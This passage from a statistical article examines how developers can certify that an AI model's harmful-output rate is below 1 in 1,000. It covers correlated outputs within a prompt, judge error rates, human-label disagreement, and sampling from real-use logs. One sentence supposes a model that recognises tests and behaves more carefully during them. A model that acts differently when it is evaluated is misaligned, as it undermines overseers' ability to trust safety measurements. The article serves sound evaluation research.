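The two p-values differ because the design effect describes the variance of an average, while the certificate depends on the probability of seeing no harmful outputs in the sample. Kaur therefore calls the design-effect shortcut a first-order heuristic and recommends the beta-binomial model. Under either method, a correlation of 0.01 is enough to deny the developer the certificate.

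The beta-binomial result is not exact either, since it depends on the shape of the beta distribution. Suppose 1 prompt in 500 leads to harm half the time and the rest never lead to harm. The average rate is 0.001 and the correlation is about 0.5, as before, but the p-value is 0.82. If instead 1 prompt in 2,000 always leads to harm and all the others do so 1 time in 2,000, the average and the correlation are the same, but the p-value is 0.21.

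The developer also can't estimate the correlation from a clean run, because it contains no harmful outputs to compare. Kaur's template for reporting such tests includes a correlation "estimated from the run, or an upper bound", but after a clean run the developer can give only an upper bound, which has to come from other evidence.

Without such evidence, the developer can still use the worst case. The chance that all 30 outputs from a prompt are clean is never higher than the chance that a single given output is clean, so the p-value can't exceed 0.90 for any distribution of rates. This amounts to counting each prompt as a single trial. The upper 95% bound on the harmful-output rate is then 3.0%, compared with 0.75% under the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.5 and 0.1% if the outputs are independent.

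### Measured correlations

Developers rarely publish the information needed to estimate the correlation between outputs. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading AI models and found that none reported how the outputs depended on one another. Anthropic's documentation of Claude 2 offers a hint, because it reports that about half of the sampled responses were harmful for one of the four prompts that led to a harmful response.

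*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) provides better evidence. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four small AI models, 20 times each, with different random seeds and temperatures (*temperature* controls how random the choice of words is). A language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the AI model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label, which Larsen presents as evidence that safety behaviour is unstable.

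The same data also show strong clustering. In the detailed results for Llama-3.1-8B, 83% of responses were refusals. If every prompt had an 83% chance of a refusal each time, only about 2% of prompts would have received the same label 20 times in a row, but 68% did. One response to a prompt is therefore a good but imperfect guide to the others.

Researchers have measured the correlation directly for other kinds of output. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people AI models name in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258 within prompts, so its 2,400 outputs carried as much information as 407 independent ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) fitted beta distributions to the results of 16 AI models on 99 programming problems. Both parameters were far below 1, so most problems were either almost always or almost never solved, and the correlation was above one third. In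 *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same AI model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

None of these studies measured harm as rare as 1 in 1,000, where the correlation could be lower. But it would have to be very low for the certificate to be valid, and these results give no reason to assume it is.

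### More prompts instead of more repeats

The simplest solution is to draw 3,000 prompts at random from the population of uses and sample one output from each. The chance that an output is harmless is the average of 1 − θ over all prompts, which is 0.999 at the threshold. The labels are independent because the developer draws each prompt independently, so the p-value is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.0497. This holds however much the prompts differ. If 1 prompt in 1,000 always leads to harm and the rest never do, a random sample of 3,000 prompts still has a 5% chance of including none of the harmful ones.

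The table shows the p-value for 3,000 clean outputs divided in different ways. The p-values for a correlation of 0.5 come from the beta-binomial model.

| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | p-value with a correlation of 0.5 | p-value if each prompt always gives the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
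| 3,000 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

A developer who has only 100 prompts can't make up for the shortage by sampling each prompt more times. If outputs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, it would take almost 6 trillion clean outputs per prompt to bring the p-value down to 0.05. With 30 outputs per prompt, 750 prompts would be enough.

Running each prompt several times helps measure an AI model's average score on that prompt. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a rule for choosing the number of repeats. The evaluator divides the average variance within prompts by the number of repeats, and stops adding repeats once the result is much smaller than the variance between the prompts' average scores. If scores on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, ten repeats reduce the result to about a tenth of the variance between prompts.

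Different prompts can also be too similar to count separately. Kaur notes that test authors often write prompts from a modest number of templates, so results within a template are correlated. For example, *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generated about 45 questions from each of a set of rules. Across 30 AI models, the correlation between questions from the same rule was between 0.87 and 0.91. The design effect was about 40, which left an effective sample size of around 130.

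Human testing can also produce outputs that are not independent, because an expert trying to provoke a harmful output usually adapts each prompt to the previous answer. According to Kaur, a hundred such prompts count as one trial, and an independent repetition would need a fresh start with a different tester or random seed.

### Ten thousand outputs per request

Repeated sampling is still useful for finding prompts that lead to harm only occasionally, but it can take many samples. Thirty outputs from a prompt with a harmful-output rate of 1 in 1,000 will all be clean 97% of the time. Angell and colleagues used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard collection, that contained no tricks to get around refusals. They put each request to five AI models, once with *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable next word, and then 10,000 times with random sampling at a temperature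 of 1.0. A trained classifier judged the outputs.

| AI model | Requests with a harmful greedy output | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from the change in decoding rather than the number of outputs, and some may come from the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1 harmless output in 10,000, it will flag at least one output for 63% of requests even if the AI model never produces a harmful one. The 17.9% figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that this judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo-3-7B's outputs, because a false-flag rate above about 2 in 100,000 would have produced a higher figure.

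The right-hand column gives shares of requests, not the overall rate of harmful outputs. It shows that many requests have a low but non-zero harmful-output rate, which a single output would almost never reveal.

Drawing 10,000 outputs for every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues developed a cheaper method based on *importance sampling*. They make an unsafe version of the AI model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which makes harmful outputs more common. They then sample from this version and correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful output, that output counts as 1/1,000 of a harmful output. For *k* sampled outputs, the estimated rate is

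(1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

where *h*(*x*) is 1 if output *x* is harmful and 0 otherwise, *p*(*x*) is its probability under the original AI model and *q*(*x*) its probability under the unsafe version.

The estimate is correct on average, and it matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. With 500 outputs, the researchers could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the AI model's internal workings, so outside auditors often can't use it. The binomial p-value doesn't apply to weighted outputs, so a developer who wanted a certificate would need to calculate the uncertainty differently.

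More efficient estimates also let the researchers study how much the wording of a request matters. They had Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had a harmful-output rate of about 1 in 8 million, so a developer who sampled it a million times would probably have found no harmful outputs. The most harmful rewrite of that request had a rate of 28%.

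### Bounds for one prompt and for a population of prompts

Nazeri and colleagues calculate bounds on the harmful-output rate for one fixed prompt. Repeated outputs from that prompt are independent, so the binomial calculation is correct. If a developer samples 3,000 outputs from one prompt and none is harmful, the developer can certify at the 0.05 level that the rate for that prompt is below 1 in 1,000. But for a claim about all prompts, the same 3,000 outputs may count as only one trial, with a p-value as high as 0.999.

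Nazeri and colleagues also have a method that doesn't rely on random sampling. A language model builds its output one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the possible outputs form a tree, and the model's probabilities give the chance of reaching each branch. The method searches for branches that the judge labels harmful and adds up their probabilities. The search may miss other harmful branches, so the total is a lower bound on the harmful-output rate. For one request about an explosive, sampling from a small Llama model gave a lower bound of zero and an upper bound of 5.2%. With the same number of generated tokens, the search gave a lower bound of 4 in 10 million.

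A lower bound can prove that an AI model is capable of a harmful output, or that its harmful-output rate for a prompt is above the threshold. It can't show that harmful outputs are rare, so the developer still needs the upper bound from sampling. Nazeri and colleagues leave the extension to distributions of prompts for future work.

Better bounds for individual prompts can't replace a larger sample of prompts. Suppose the developer proved that all 100 sampled prompts had a harmful-output rate of exactly zero. If 1 prompt in 1,000 in the population always produces harmful output, a random sample of 100 still has a 90% chance of containing no such prompts.

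Angell and colleagues used the estimated rates for a random 30% of their 7,725 rewritten requests to predict the highest rate among the rest, and found that the predictions were accurate. But because they divided the rewrites and not the original requests, nearly every request must have had rewrites in both groups. The test therefore supports predictions about new wordings of known requests much more than predictions about new kinds of request.

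### Fixed benchmarks and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction between two quantities that evaluators often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is an AI model's performance on a benchmark's questions. *Generalized accuracy* is its performance on all questions of the kind the benchmark contains.

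For the developer with 100 prompts, the corresponding quantities are the average harmful-output rate on those prompts and the average rate on all prompts like them. The simple calculation is valid for the 100 prompts because differences between their rates can only make a clean result less likely. The developer can therefore certify the model on these 100 prompts, but the p-value for all prompts like them could be as high as 0.90.

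Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes their work, confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they allow for the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual method, which treats each question's score as one observation, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

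The NIST report also recommends *generalized linear mixed models*, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version for harmful outputs, prompt *i* has a rate θᵢ given by

log(θᵢ / (1 − θᵢ)) = μ + *u*ᵢ

where μ is the same for all prompts and *u*ᵢ describes how much prompt *i* differs from the others. Analysts usually assume that the *u*ᵢ follow a normal distribution and estimate its variance from the data. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a term of this kind for each prompt to account for repeated outputs on benchmarks that include SafetyBench, a safety test.

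Mixed models can give narrower confidence intervals for generalized accuracy. They also estimate each question's difficulty and separate the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers to the same question. In the NIST study, AI models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, one about reading tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, the AI models were more consistent on each question, but their performance varied more from question to question, so repeated answers would have been less informative.

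NIST says mixed models require more assumptions about the data but also provide some ways to check them. Those checks work best when an AI model gives a reasonable number of both right and wrong answers. After 3,000 harmless outputs and no harmful ones, a mixed model fits the data almost perfectly with any variance between prompts, as long as μ is low enough. The developer would therefore have to get the variance from another source, and the p-value would depend on that choice.

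### Correlation that leaves no trace

When outputs cluster by prompt, the developer knows which outputs belong together. Correlation across the whole sample is harder to handle because the data may contain no information about it, as Hennig (2023) proves in *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations*.

Hennig considers *n* observations from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², where every pair of observations has the same correlation ρ. Such data arise if each observation is

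*X*ᵢ = μ + *Z* + *E*ᵢ

where *E*ᵢ is a separate random error for each observation and *Z* is a single random error that they all share. An example is a thermometer that reads too high or too low by the same unknown amount every time. The readings scatter around the wrong temperature in the same way that readings from an accurate thermometer scatter around the right one.

The proof uses the distribution of the observations given their average, which is the same as for independent observations with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The scatter of the data therefore depends only on the product (1 − ρ)σ², which could come from a small variance and no correlation or from a larger variance and a high correlation. The average doesn't help either, because there is only one, and a shift caused by *Z* looks the same as a different μ. Hennig concludes that no estimator of ρ can converge on the true value as the sample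 grows, and that no test can distinguish between two values of ρ.

A tiny correlation of this kind can make a test reject true hypotheses far too often. With 3,000 observations and a correlation of 0.001, the standard two-sided test at the 5% level rejects a true hypothesis about the mean 33% of the time. With 300,000 observations, it does so 91% of the time. The test assumes that the error in the average shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, but a larger sample does not reduce the error from *Z*.

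Clustering by prompt causes a milder version of the same problem. Hennig also shows that if the number of groups is fixed, adding observations to each group can't make the estimate of the overall mean arbitrarily precise. This is why a developer with 100 prompts gains so little from sampling more outputs per prompt.

### A condition shared by the whole run

Harmful and harmless labels can hide a shared error just as well. Suppose an AI model runs behind a filter that works on half of all days, chosen at random. On those days no harmful outputs get through, and on the others 2 in 1,000 do. Over a year, the harmful-output rate is 1 in 1,000, exactly at the threshold. If the developer draws all 3,000 outputs on one randomly chosen day, the probability that they are all clean is

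0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.998³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.50

The true p-value is therefore 0.50, and this AI model would receive a false certificate half the time, even though the correlation between any two labels from the same day is only 0.001. Every label is "harmless" on a day when the filter works, and about six harmful outputs appear at random places in the sample on a day when it doesn't. The labels look like independent draws in both cases because they are independent within a single day.

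Drawing 3,000 different prompts doesn't help, since the filter affects all of them. A larger sample from the same day doesn't help either, because the p-value stays at 0.50 even with 300,000 outputs. An imperfect filter can cause the same problem. If the rate is 0.0002 on half of all days and 0.0018 on the rest, the p-value for 3,000 clean outputs is 0.28.

Repeating the run under fresh conditions does help. Hennig notes that the correlation between normal observations can be estimated if the whole sequence is repeated independently. For the developer, this would mean spreading the test over several randomly chosen days. The p-value for a clean result falls to 0.077 with 300 outputs on each of 10 days, to 0.058 with 100 on each of 30 days, and to just below 0.05 with 106 on each of 30 days.

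These figures depend on knowing how the filter behaves. A developer who doesn't know that the filter sometimes fails has no reason to spread the test over days rather than, say, data centres or software versions. Hennig finds that analysts can detect dependence in data only if they specify in advance what to look for, and only if the dependence follows a known order or grouping or makes certain results unusually common or rare. Otherwise, they can justify assuming independence only from knowledge of the subject and of how the data came about. The developer could get this knowledge about the filter from server logs.

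Repetition also works only if the condition changes between runs. If an AI model recognises tests and behaves more carefully in all of them, testing on more days will not average out that effect.

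## When the judge of harm makes mistakes

Even if the outputs are independent, the p-value of 0.0497 is wrong when the judge misses harmful outputs or flags harmless ones. A developer who knows how often each mistake happens can correct the test with simple arithmetic. Measuring those error rates is much harder, because at a threshold of 1 in 1,000, even a rare mistake can be more common than harm.

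### Two error rates and a converted threshold

The judge's *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of harmful outputs that it flags as harmful. Its *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. If the harmful-output rate is *r*, the share of all outputs that the judge flags is

*r* × TPR + (1 − *r*) × FPR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *r*

This share rises with *r* as long as the TPR is higher than the FPR. A test of whether the harmful-output rate is below the threshold is then equivalent to a test of whether the share of flagged outputs is below a *converted threshold*:

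FPR + (TPR − FPR) × threshold

Suppose the judge in the running example misses half of all harmful outputs and never flags a harmless one. The converted threshold is 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005, so the p-value for 3,000 clean labels is 0.9995³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.22 instead of 0.05. The developer would need 5,990 clean labels to issue the certificate.

False alarms make it harder to distinguish a harmless AI model from one at the threshold. If the judge catches all harm but also flags 1% of harmless outputs, the converted threshold is 0.01099, while an AI model that never produces harm has 0.01 of its outputs flagged. In a sample of 3,000, those rates give about 33 and 30 flags, and chance alone moves the count by five or six. Even with both error rates known exactly, the developer would need about 270,000 judge labels for an 80% chance of certifying an AI model with a harmful-output rate of 1 in 2,000, compared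 with 19,400 if the judge were perfect.

A run with no flags largely rules out this second problem, because a judge with an FPR of 1% would almost never label 3,000 outputs without flagging any. False alarms can only make such a run less likely, so the developer can then safely calculate the p-value as if the FPR were zero, and needs other evidence only for the TPR.

### Estimating the error rates from human labels

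Feng and colleagues use human labels to estimate both error rates. Their test has four steps:

1. People label a small *calibration set* of outputs, and the judge labels the same outputs. Comparing the two sets of labels gives estimates of the TPR and FPR.
2. The developer uses these estimates to calculate the converted threshold, *t*.
3. The judge alone labels a much larger set of outputs.
4. The developer issues the certificate if the share of flagged outputs in the large set is below a cut-off somewhat lower than *t*.

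At the 0.05 level, the cut-off is

*t* − 1.645 × √( *t*(1 − *t*)/*N* + *a*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*h*₁ + (1 − *a*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*h*₀ )

where *a* is the original threshold, *N* is the number of outputs in the large set, and *h*₁ and *h*₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs in the calibration set. The three terms under the root allow for chance variation in the large set, in the estimated TPR and in the estimated FPR.

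Feng and colleagues first tried the test on simulated data, with a threshold of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. If 25 of the 100 human-labelled outputs are failures, and the judge flags 23 of those and 3 of the other 75, the TPR is 92%, the FPR is 4% and the converted threshold is 26%. The cut-off is 22.4%, which corresponds to a failure rate of 20.9%. A *direct test*, which uses only the 100 human labels, would require a measured failure rate below 17.9%, so the judge makes it easier for a good AI model to pass.

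If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, a failure rate of up to 24.2% would pass. Feng and colleagues call this ideal case the oracle, and they call the difference in power between it and any practical test the "oracle gap". In this example, 96% of the variance comes from the 100 human labels, so more judge labels would hardly narrow the gap.

In the simulations, the test kept the rate of false certificates below 5% even with very poor judges. It certified more good AI models than the direct test only if the judge was accurate enough. When the judge caught 95% of harmful outputs (its TPR), the test did much better than direct testing if the judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless outputs (its FPR), but no better if it wrongly flagged 50%.

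The experiments on real data used three datasets. In Jigsaw Toxic Comment and Hate Speech Offensive, the failures were mistakes by small language models in classifying comments and tweets. In SafeRLHF, they were unsafe responses by Alpaca-7B, an older chatbot. The results broadly matched the theory, but these failures were common (one classifier was wrong 41% of the time), and the thresholds ranged from 1% to 99%.

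In one run, the test wrongly passed the classifier with the 41% error rate at a threshold of 30%. The calibration set had only 25 tweets, and the judge wrongly flagged 9 of the classifier's 17 correct answers in it. This put the estimated FPR at 53% and the converted threshold at 67%. The judge flagged 45% of the answers in the large set, which was below that threshold, so the classifier passed. Overestimating the FPR is dangerous because the developer then dismisses real failures as false alarms.

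### The guarantee and its remainder

In their abstract, Feng and colleagues promise "finite-sample" control of false certificates, meaning control that holds for the sample sizes people actually use. Their Theorem 5.1 is weaker. It limits the rate of false certificates to the significance level plus a remainder of order

1/√*N* + 1/√*h*₁ + 1/√*h*₀

For 10,000 judge labels, 25 human-labelled failures and 75 successes, these terms add up to 0.33, and the constant that multiplies them in the theorem is unspecified. So the evidence that false certificates stay below 5% at these sample sizes comes from the simulations. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximations may be imprecise when failures are rare, and suggest replacing them with exact Clopper-Pearson bounds.

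### The test at a threshold of 1 in 1,000

The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is hard to estimate when harmful outputs are rare. If an AI model's harmful-output rate is exactly at the threshold, a random calibration set of 100 outputs has only a 9.5% chance of containing any harmful output. If the set contains none, the TPR estimate is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

The developer could collect harmful outputs deliberately, for example with provocative prompts, but a handful is not enough. Suppose the judge catches 80% of harmful outputs and never flags a harmless one, and the calibration set has five harmful outputs. There is a 33% chance that the judge catches all five. The estimated TPR is then 100%, and the formula allows for no error in that estimate. With 100,000 judge labels, an AI model exactly at the threshold is wrongly certified about 22% of the time, rather than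 5%. An exact bound would avoid this, because catching five out of five shows with 95% confidence only that the TPR is above 55%. Showing that it is above 95% would require the judge to catch 59 out of 59.

Adding harmful outputs also affects which correction the developer can use. The main alternative to the test of Feng and colleagues is *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which starts from the failure rate in the human labels and adjusts it:

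human-labelled rate + λ × (share flagged in the large set − share flagged in the calibration set)

If the judge flags a larger share of the calibration set than of the large set, the calibration set probably contains more harm by chance, so the formula lowers the estimate. The original version sets λ to 1, and a later one, PPI++, chooses λ to minimize the variance. In most of the experiments by Feng and colleagues, PPI certified more good AI models than their own test, though fewer than the oracle. They defend their test by arguing that developers can learn from it how the judge errs, which helps them choose a better one.

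PPI relies on the calibration set and the large set having the same harm rate, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Suppose half of the calibration set is harmful, the AI model's true rate is 0.1%, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. The judge then flags 45.5% of the calibration set and 1.089% of the large set. With λ = 1, the estimated rate is 50% + 1.089% − 45.5% ≈ 5.6%, or 56 times the true rate.

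Lee and colleagues instead recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

harmful-output rate = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the same example, the formula gives (1.089% − 1%) / 89% = 0.1%, which is correct. It works with any mix of harmful and harmless outputs in the calibration set, provided the judge's error rates are the same on that set as on the outputs being tested.

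### How many human labels the false-positive rate needs

A developer can collect extra harmful outputs, but the FPR has to be known very precisely when harm is rare. Suppose the true FPR is 1% and the developer wants to certify an AI model with a rate of 1 in 2,000. The shares of flagged outputs at that rate and at the threshold differ by only 0.0005. To detect this difference, the developer needs an estimate of the FPR with a standard error of about 0.0003, and the number of human labels that takes is

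0.01 × 0.99 / 0.0003² = 110,000

Even then, with unlimited judge labels, the AI model would pass only about half the time. A direct test with 19,400 human labels would certify it 80% of the time, so using the judge makes certification harder.

Feng and colleagues derive when a judge is worth using. Suppose an AI model's harmful-output rate is 1 in 2,000 and the threshold is 1 in 1,000. A judge that catches all harm is worth using only if it wrongly flags fewer than about 1 in 2,000 harmless outputs, and a judge that never raises false alarms is worth using only if it catches more than 80% of harmful outputs. Lee and colleagues reach a similar result for estimating a rate. If the rate is 1 in 1,000 and the judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless outputs, it has to be right 99.9% of the time to beat human labels alone.

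Some judges may meet this standard on easy material, as the low false-flag rate of Angell and colleagues' classifier suggests, but judges do far worse on harder material. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open safety judges on 100 responses to harmful requests. Human annotators had labelled half of the responses harmful, and the judges' false-positive rates were between 10% and 22%.

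### Having people review every flag

The developer can remove false alarms with little work by having people check every output that the judge flags and counting only the confirmed ones as harmful. Out of 3,000 outputs, people would check about 30 if the judge's FPR is 1% and about 360 if it is 12%. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the FPR falls to zero and the converted threshold becomes TPR × 0.001.

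The only remaining error is missed harm, and its effect depends on the judge. The table uses the miss rates that Eiras and colleagues measured on the original responses and on the same responses after a language model rewrote them as stories. The p-values are for 3,000 outputs with no confirmed harm.

| Judge | Harm missed, original responses | p-value | Harm missed, rewritten as stories | p-value |
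|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 0.053 | 12% | 0.071 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 0.056 | 2% | 0.053 |
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 0.071 | 36% | 0.15 |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 0.22 | 70% | 0.41 |

None of these p-values is low enough for a certificate, but with the better judges, a slightly larger sample would make them low enough. If the judge misses 12% of harmful outputs, the developer needs 3,403 outputs instead of 2,995. The miss rates are uncertain, because each comes from only 50 harmful responses. WildGuard missed one of the 50, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 9%.

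Reviewing only the outputs that a judge flags can't reveal what share of harmful outputs it misses, however many flags people review. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 outputs that an automatic judge had flagged in attacks on four AI models. Only 1,437 of these outputs (22%) were harmful. The researchers did not label the unflagged outputs, since nearly all of those would have been harmless, so the data can't show how much harm the judge missed.

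To find out how much harm the judge misses, a developer has to have people label a random sample of unflagged outputs, and this soon takes as much labeling as testing the AI model without the judge. If the model's harmful-output rate is at the threshold and the judge misses half of the harmful outputs, about 1 in 2,000 unflagged outputs is harmful. To show that the rate among unflagged outputs is lower than that, people would need to label 5,990 of them and find none harmful, twice as many as for a direct test of the model. Alternatively, the developer can measure the judge's TPR on harmful outputs from elsewhere, such as older AI models or deliberate attacks, and assume that it is the same for this model's outputs.

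### Putting limits on the judge's errors

Developers often have some idea of how accurate a judge is. Feng and colleagues used this kind of knowledge to restrict the estimated error rates to a fixed range, and good AI models then passed more often. Their narrowest ranges were within 1% to 5% of the judge's true error rates, which a developer would not know. They warn that the test may give too many false certificates if the true rates lie outside the range.

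Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, treats the failure rate, the TPR and the FPR as unknowns and finds the values that make all the human and judge labels most probable, while keeping the TPR and FPR within set limits. On real data, it reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that also groups outputs by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

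Shen and colleagues calculate the limits from the same human labels that they use in the rest of the estimate, not from outside knowledge of the judge. The limits are those of 75% credible intervals, so each interval leaves a 1 in 4 chance that the true value is outside it. They note that their theory does not cover using the same labels twice, although doing so worked well in their experiments.

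Incorrect limits on the judge's TPR and FPR cause a bias that collecting more labels does not remove. Shen and colleagues prove this for the simplest case, in which the developer fixes the TPR and FPR at single values. They also show that errors in the TPR and FPR matter in the ratio *r* to 1 − *r*, where *r* is the harmful-output rate. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, an error in the assumed FPR therefore matters 999 times as much as an equal error in the assumed TPR.

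For example, suppose the developer assumes a fixed false positive rate of 1.1% when it is really 1.0%, and the judge catches all harm. If the AI model is exactly at the threshold, the judge flags 1.099% of its outputs. That is slightly less than the 1.1% the developer would expect from false alarms alone, so with enough judge labels the estimated harmful-output rate is zero.

An interval requires less precise knowledge than a single value, but with few human labels the intervals are too wide to help at this threshold. If the judge wrongly flags one of 100 harmless outputs, a 75% interval for the FPR is two to three percentage points wide, more than 20 times the threshold. The method was also designed to reduce an estimate's average error. A slightly biased estimate can have a smaller average error and still lead to too many false certificates, and Shen and colleagues did not test how often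 that happens.

### Whether error rates carry over to new outputs

All these corrections assume that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in the calibration set as in the test. The story experiment is evidence against this. Rewriting the responses as stories raised the HarmBench classifier's miss rate from 12% to 36%, although human annotators gave both versions the same labels. Turning the responses into bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges. If a developer measures the TPR on plain answers and the AI model's harmful outputs are mostly fiction, the certificate will be based on the wrong TPR.

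A judge's error rates can also depend on which AI model wrote the output. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models grade two AI models' answers to exam questions. The two models were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge's TPR minus its FPR, a standard measure of how well a judge tells two classes apart, was 0.38 for Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was actually 5 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but when Fiedler corrected both scores with a single set of error rates, it appeared to be 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. For mathematics, the judge's performance on the two AI models did not differ clearly, but the shared correction still produced a significant difference in accuracy where there was almost none.

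These judges graded correctness, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found similar differences when judges grade harm. On sets of outputs that were half harmful and half harmless by human labels, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct harmful requests and up to 58% of the time on Gemma-27B's. The paper concludes that judges are little better than a coin flip in tests with adversarial attacks. That conclusion applies to difficult cases, because another judge had already flagged every output in the study. On ordinary outputs, most of which are obviously harmless, the same judges would be right much more often.

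Using several judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. If two judges each miss 10% of harmful outputs, only 1% get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that for some kinds of request its four judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

Training the AI model can also make the judge less reliable. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* warns that relying on learned evaluators can create dependencies that violate the assumptions behind a certificate, so a system can appear certified while breaking its safety constraints. For example, if the developer has used the judge to train the AI model, the model may have stopped producing the kinds of harm the judge catches. The remaining harmful outputs are then mostly ones the judge misses, and a TPR measured before training will be too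 high.

### When people disagree about harm

The corrections also assume that human labels are correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or settle disagreements by a fixed procedure. Feng and colleagues describe disagreement over subjective matters, including safety, as an unsolved problem for their test, and stress that a certificate is only as good as the human labels it relies on.

People seem to agree on whether most responses to openly harmful requests are harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers checked 90 harmfulness labels from hired annotators and agreed with 95% of them. When Eiras and colleagues had the rewritten responses labelled again, 99% to 100% of the new labels matched the old ones. Neither check used a random sample of everyday outputs. People would probably agree on a larger share of those, but at a threshold of 1 in 1,000, a few disputed outputs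 can change the result.

Some disagreements are about what counts as harmful, so more careful labelling won't resolve them. The annotators in *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a five-point scale and counted an output as harmful from the third point up, which includes partial answers with heavy caveats. They also counted instructions that would not work, as long as the output was an attempt to comply. Another team might reasonably exclude both, and would measure a lower harmful-output rate for the same AI model.

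The rule for combining labels can matter just as much. Suppose 1 in 500 outputs is borderline, so that each reviewer has a one-in-three chance of calling it harmful, and everyone agrees that the rest are harmless. The harmful-output rate then depends on whose opinion counts:

| Rule | Harmful outputs per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 0.67 |
| At least two of three reviewers must call it harmful | 0.52 |
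| Any one of three reviewers can call it harmful | 1.41 |

The AI model is below the threshold under the first two rules and above it under the third. None of these figures is a measurement error that a better judge could correct. The developer therefore has to choose the rule when it defines harm, before anyone labels the outputs.

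## From test prompts to deployed use

Even if everyone agrees on what counts as harmful and the judge never makes a mistake, the 3,000 clean outputs are evidence only about the kind of use the developer sampled. People will read the certificate as a claim about the AI model they are using. If as few as 1 in 1,000 real requests are unlike anything in the test, a model can pass every test and still have a harmful-output rate that reaches the threshold in real use.

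### Drawing outputs from a log of real use

The easiest case is an AI model that people already use. Suppose the developer has a complete log of the million outputs that the AI model produced last month. A computer picks 3,000 of them at random, and none is harmful. If exactly 1,000 of the million were harmful, the chance of picking none of those would be 4.95%. (The figure is slightly below the usual 4.97% because the computer can't pick the same output twice.)

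This calculation doesn't assume that the AI model's outputs are independent, or that each had the same chance of being harmful. The million outputs already exist, and each is either harmful or not. All 1,000 harmful ones might come from a single user, or from one afternoon when a filter failed, and the chance of missing all of them would still be 4.95%. The only randomness is in the computer's choice of outputs, which the developer controls and can document. Statisticians call this *design-based inference*, because the probabilities come from the design of the study rather than from a theory of how the data arose.

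Fisher made the argument for experiments in 1935. He pointed out that assigning patients at random is enough to justify a test of whether a treatment works, without the standard test's assumption that patients' results follow a bell curve. Suppose a researcher picks four of eight patients at random for treatment, and those four recover fastest. There are 70 ways to choose four patients from eight, so if the treatment makes no difference, the researcher had a 1 in 70 chance of picking the four who would recover fastest, whatever the distribution of recovery times.

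Stark contrasts such probabilities with those that exist only because an analyst invented a statistical model. In one of his examples, a consultant estimated how many birds a wind farm kills. The consultant's model treats each bird that approaches a turbine as if it tossed a biased coin to decide whether to fly into the blades, and all birds at that turbine use the same coin, regardless of species or weather. Stark objects that the analysis is then about the coin instead of the birds.

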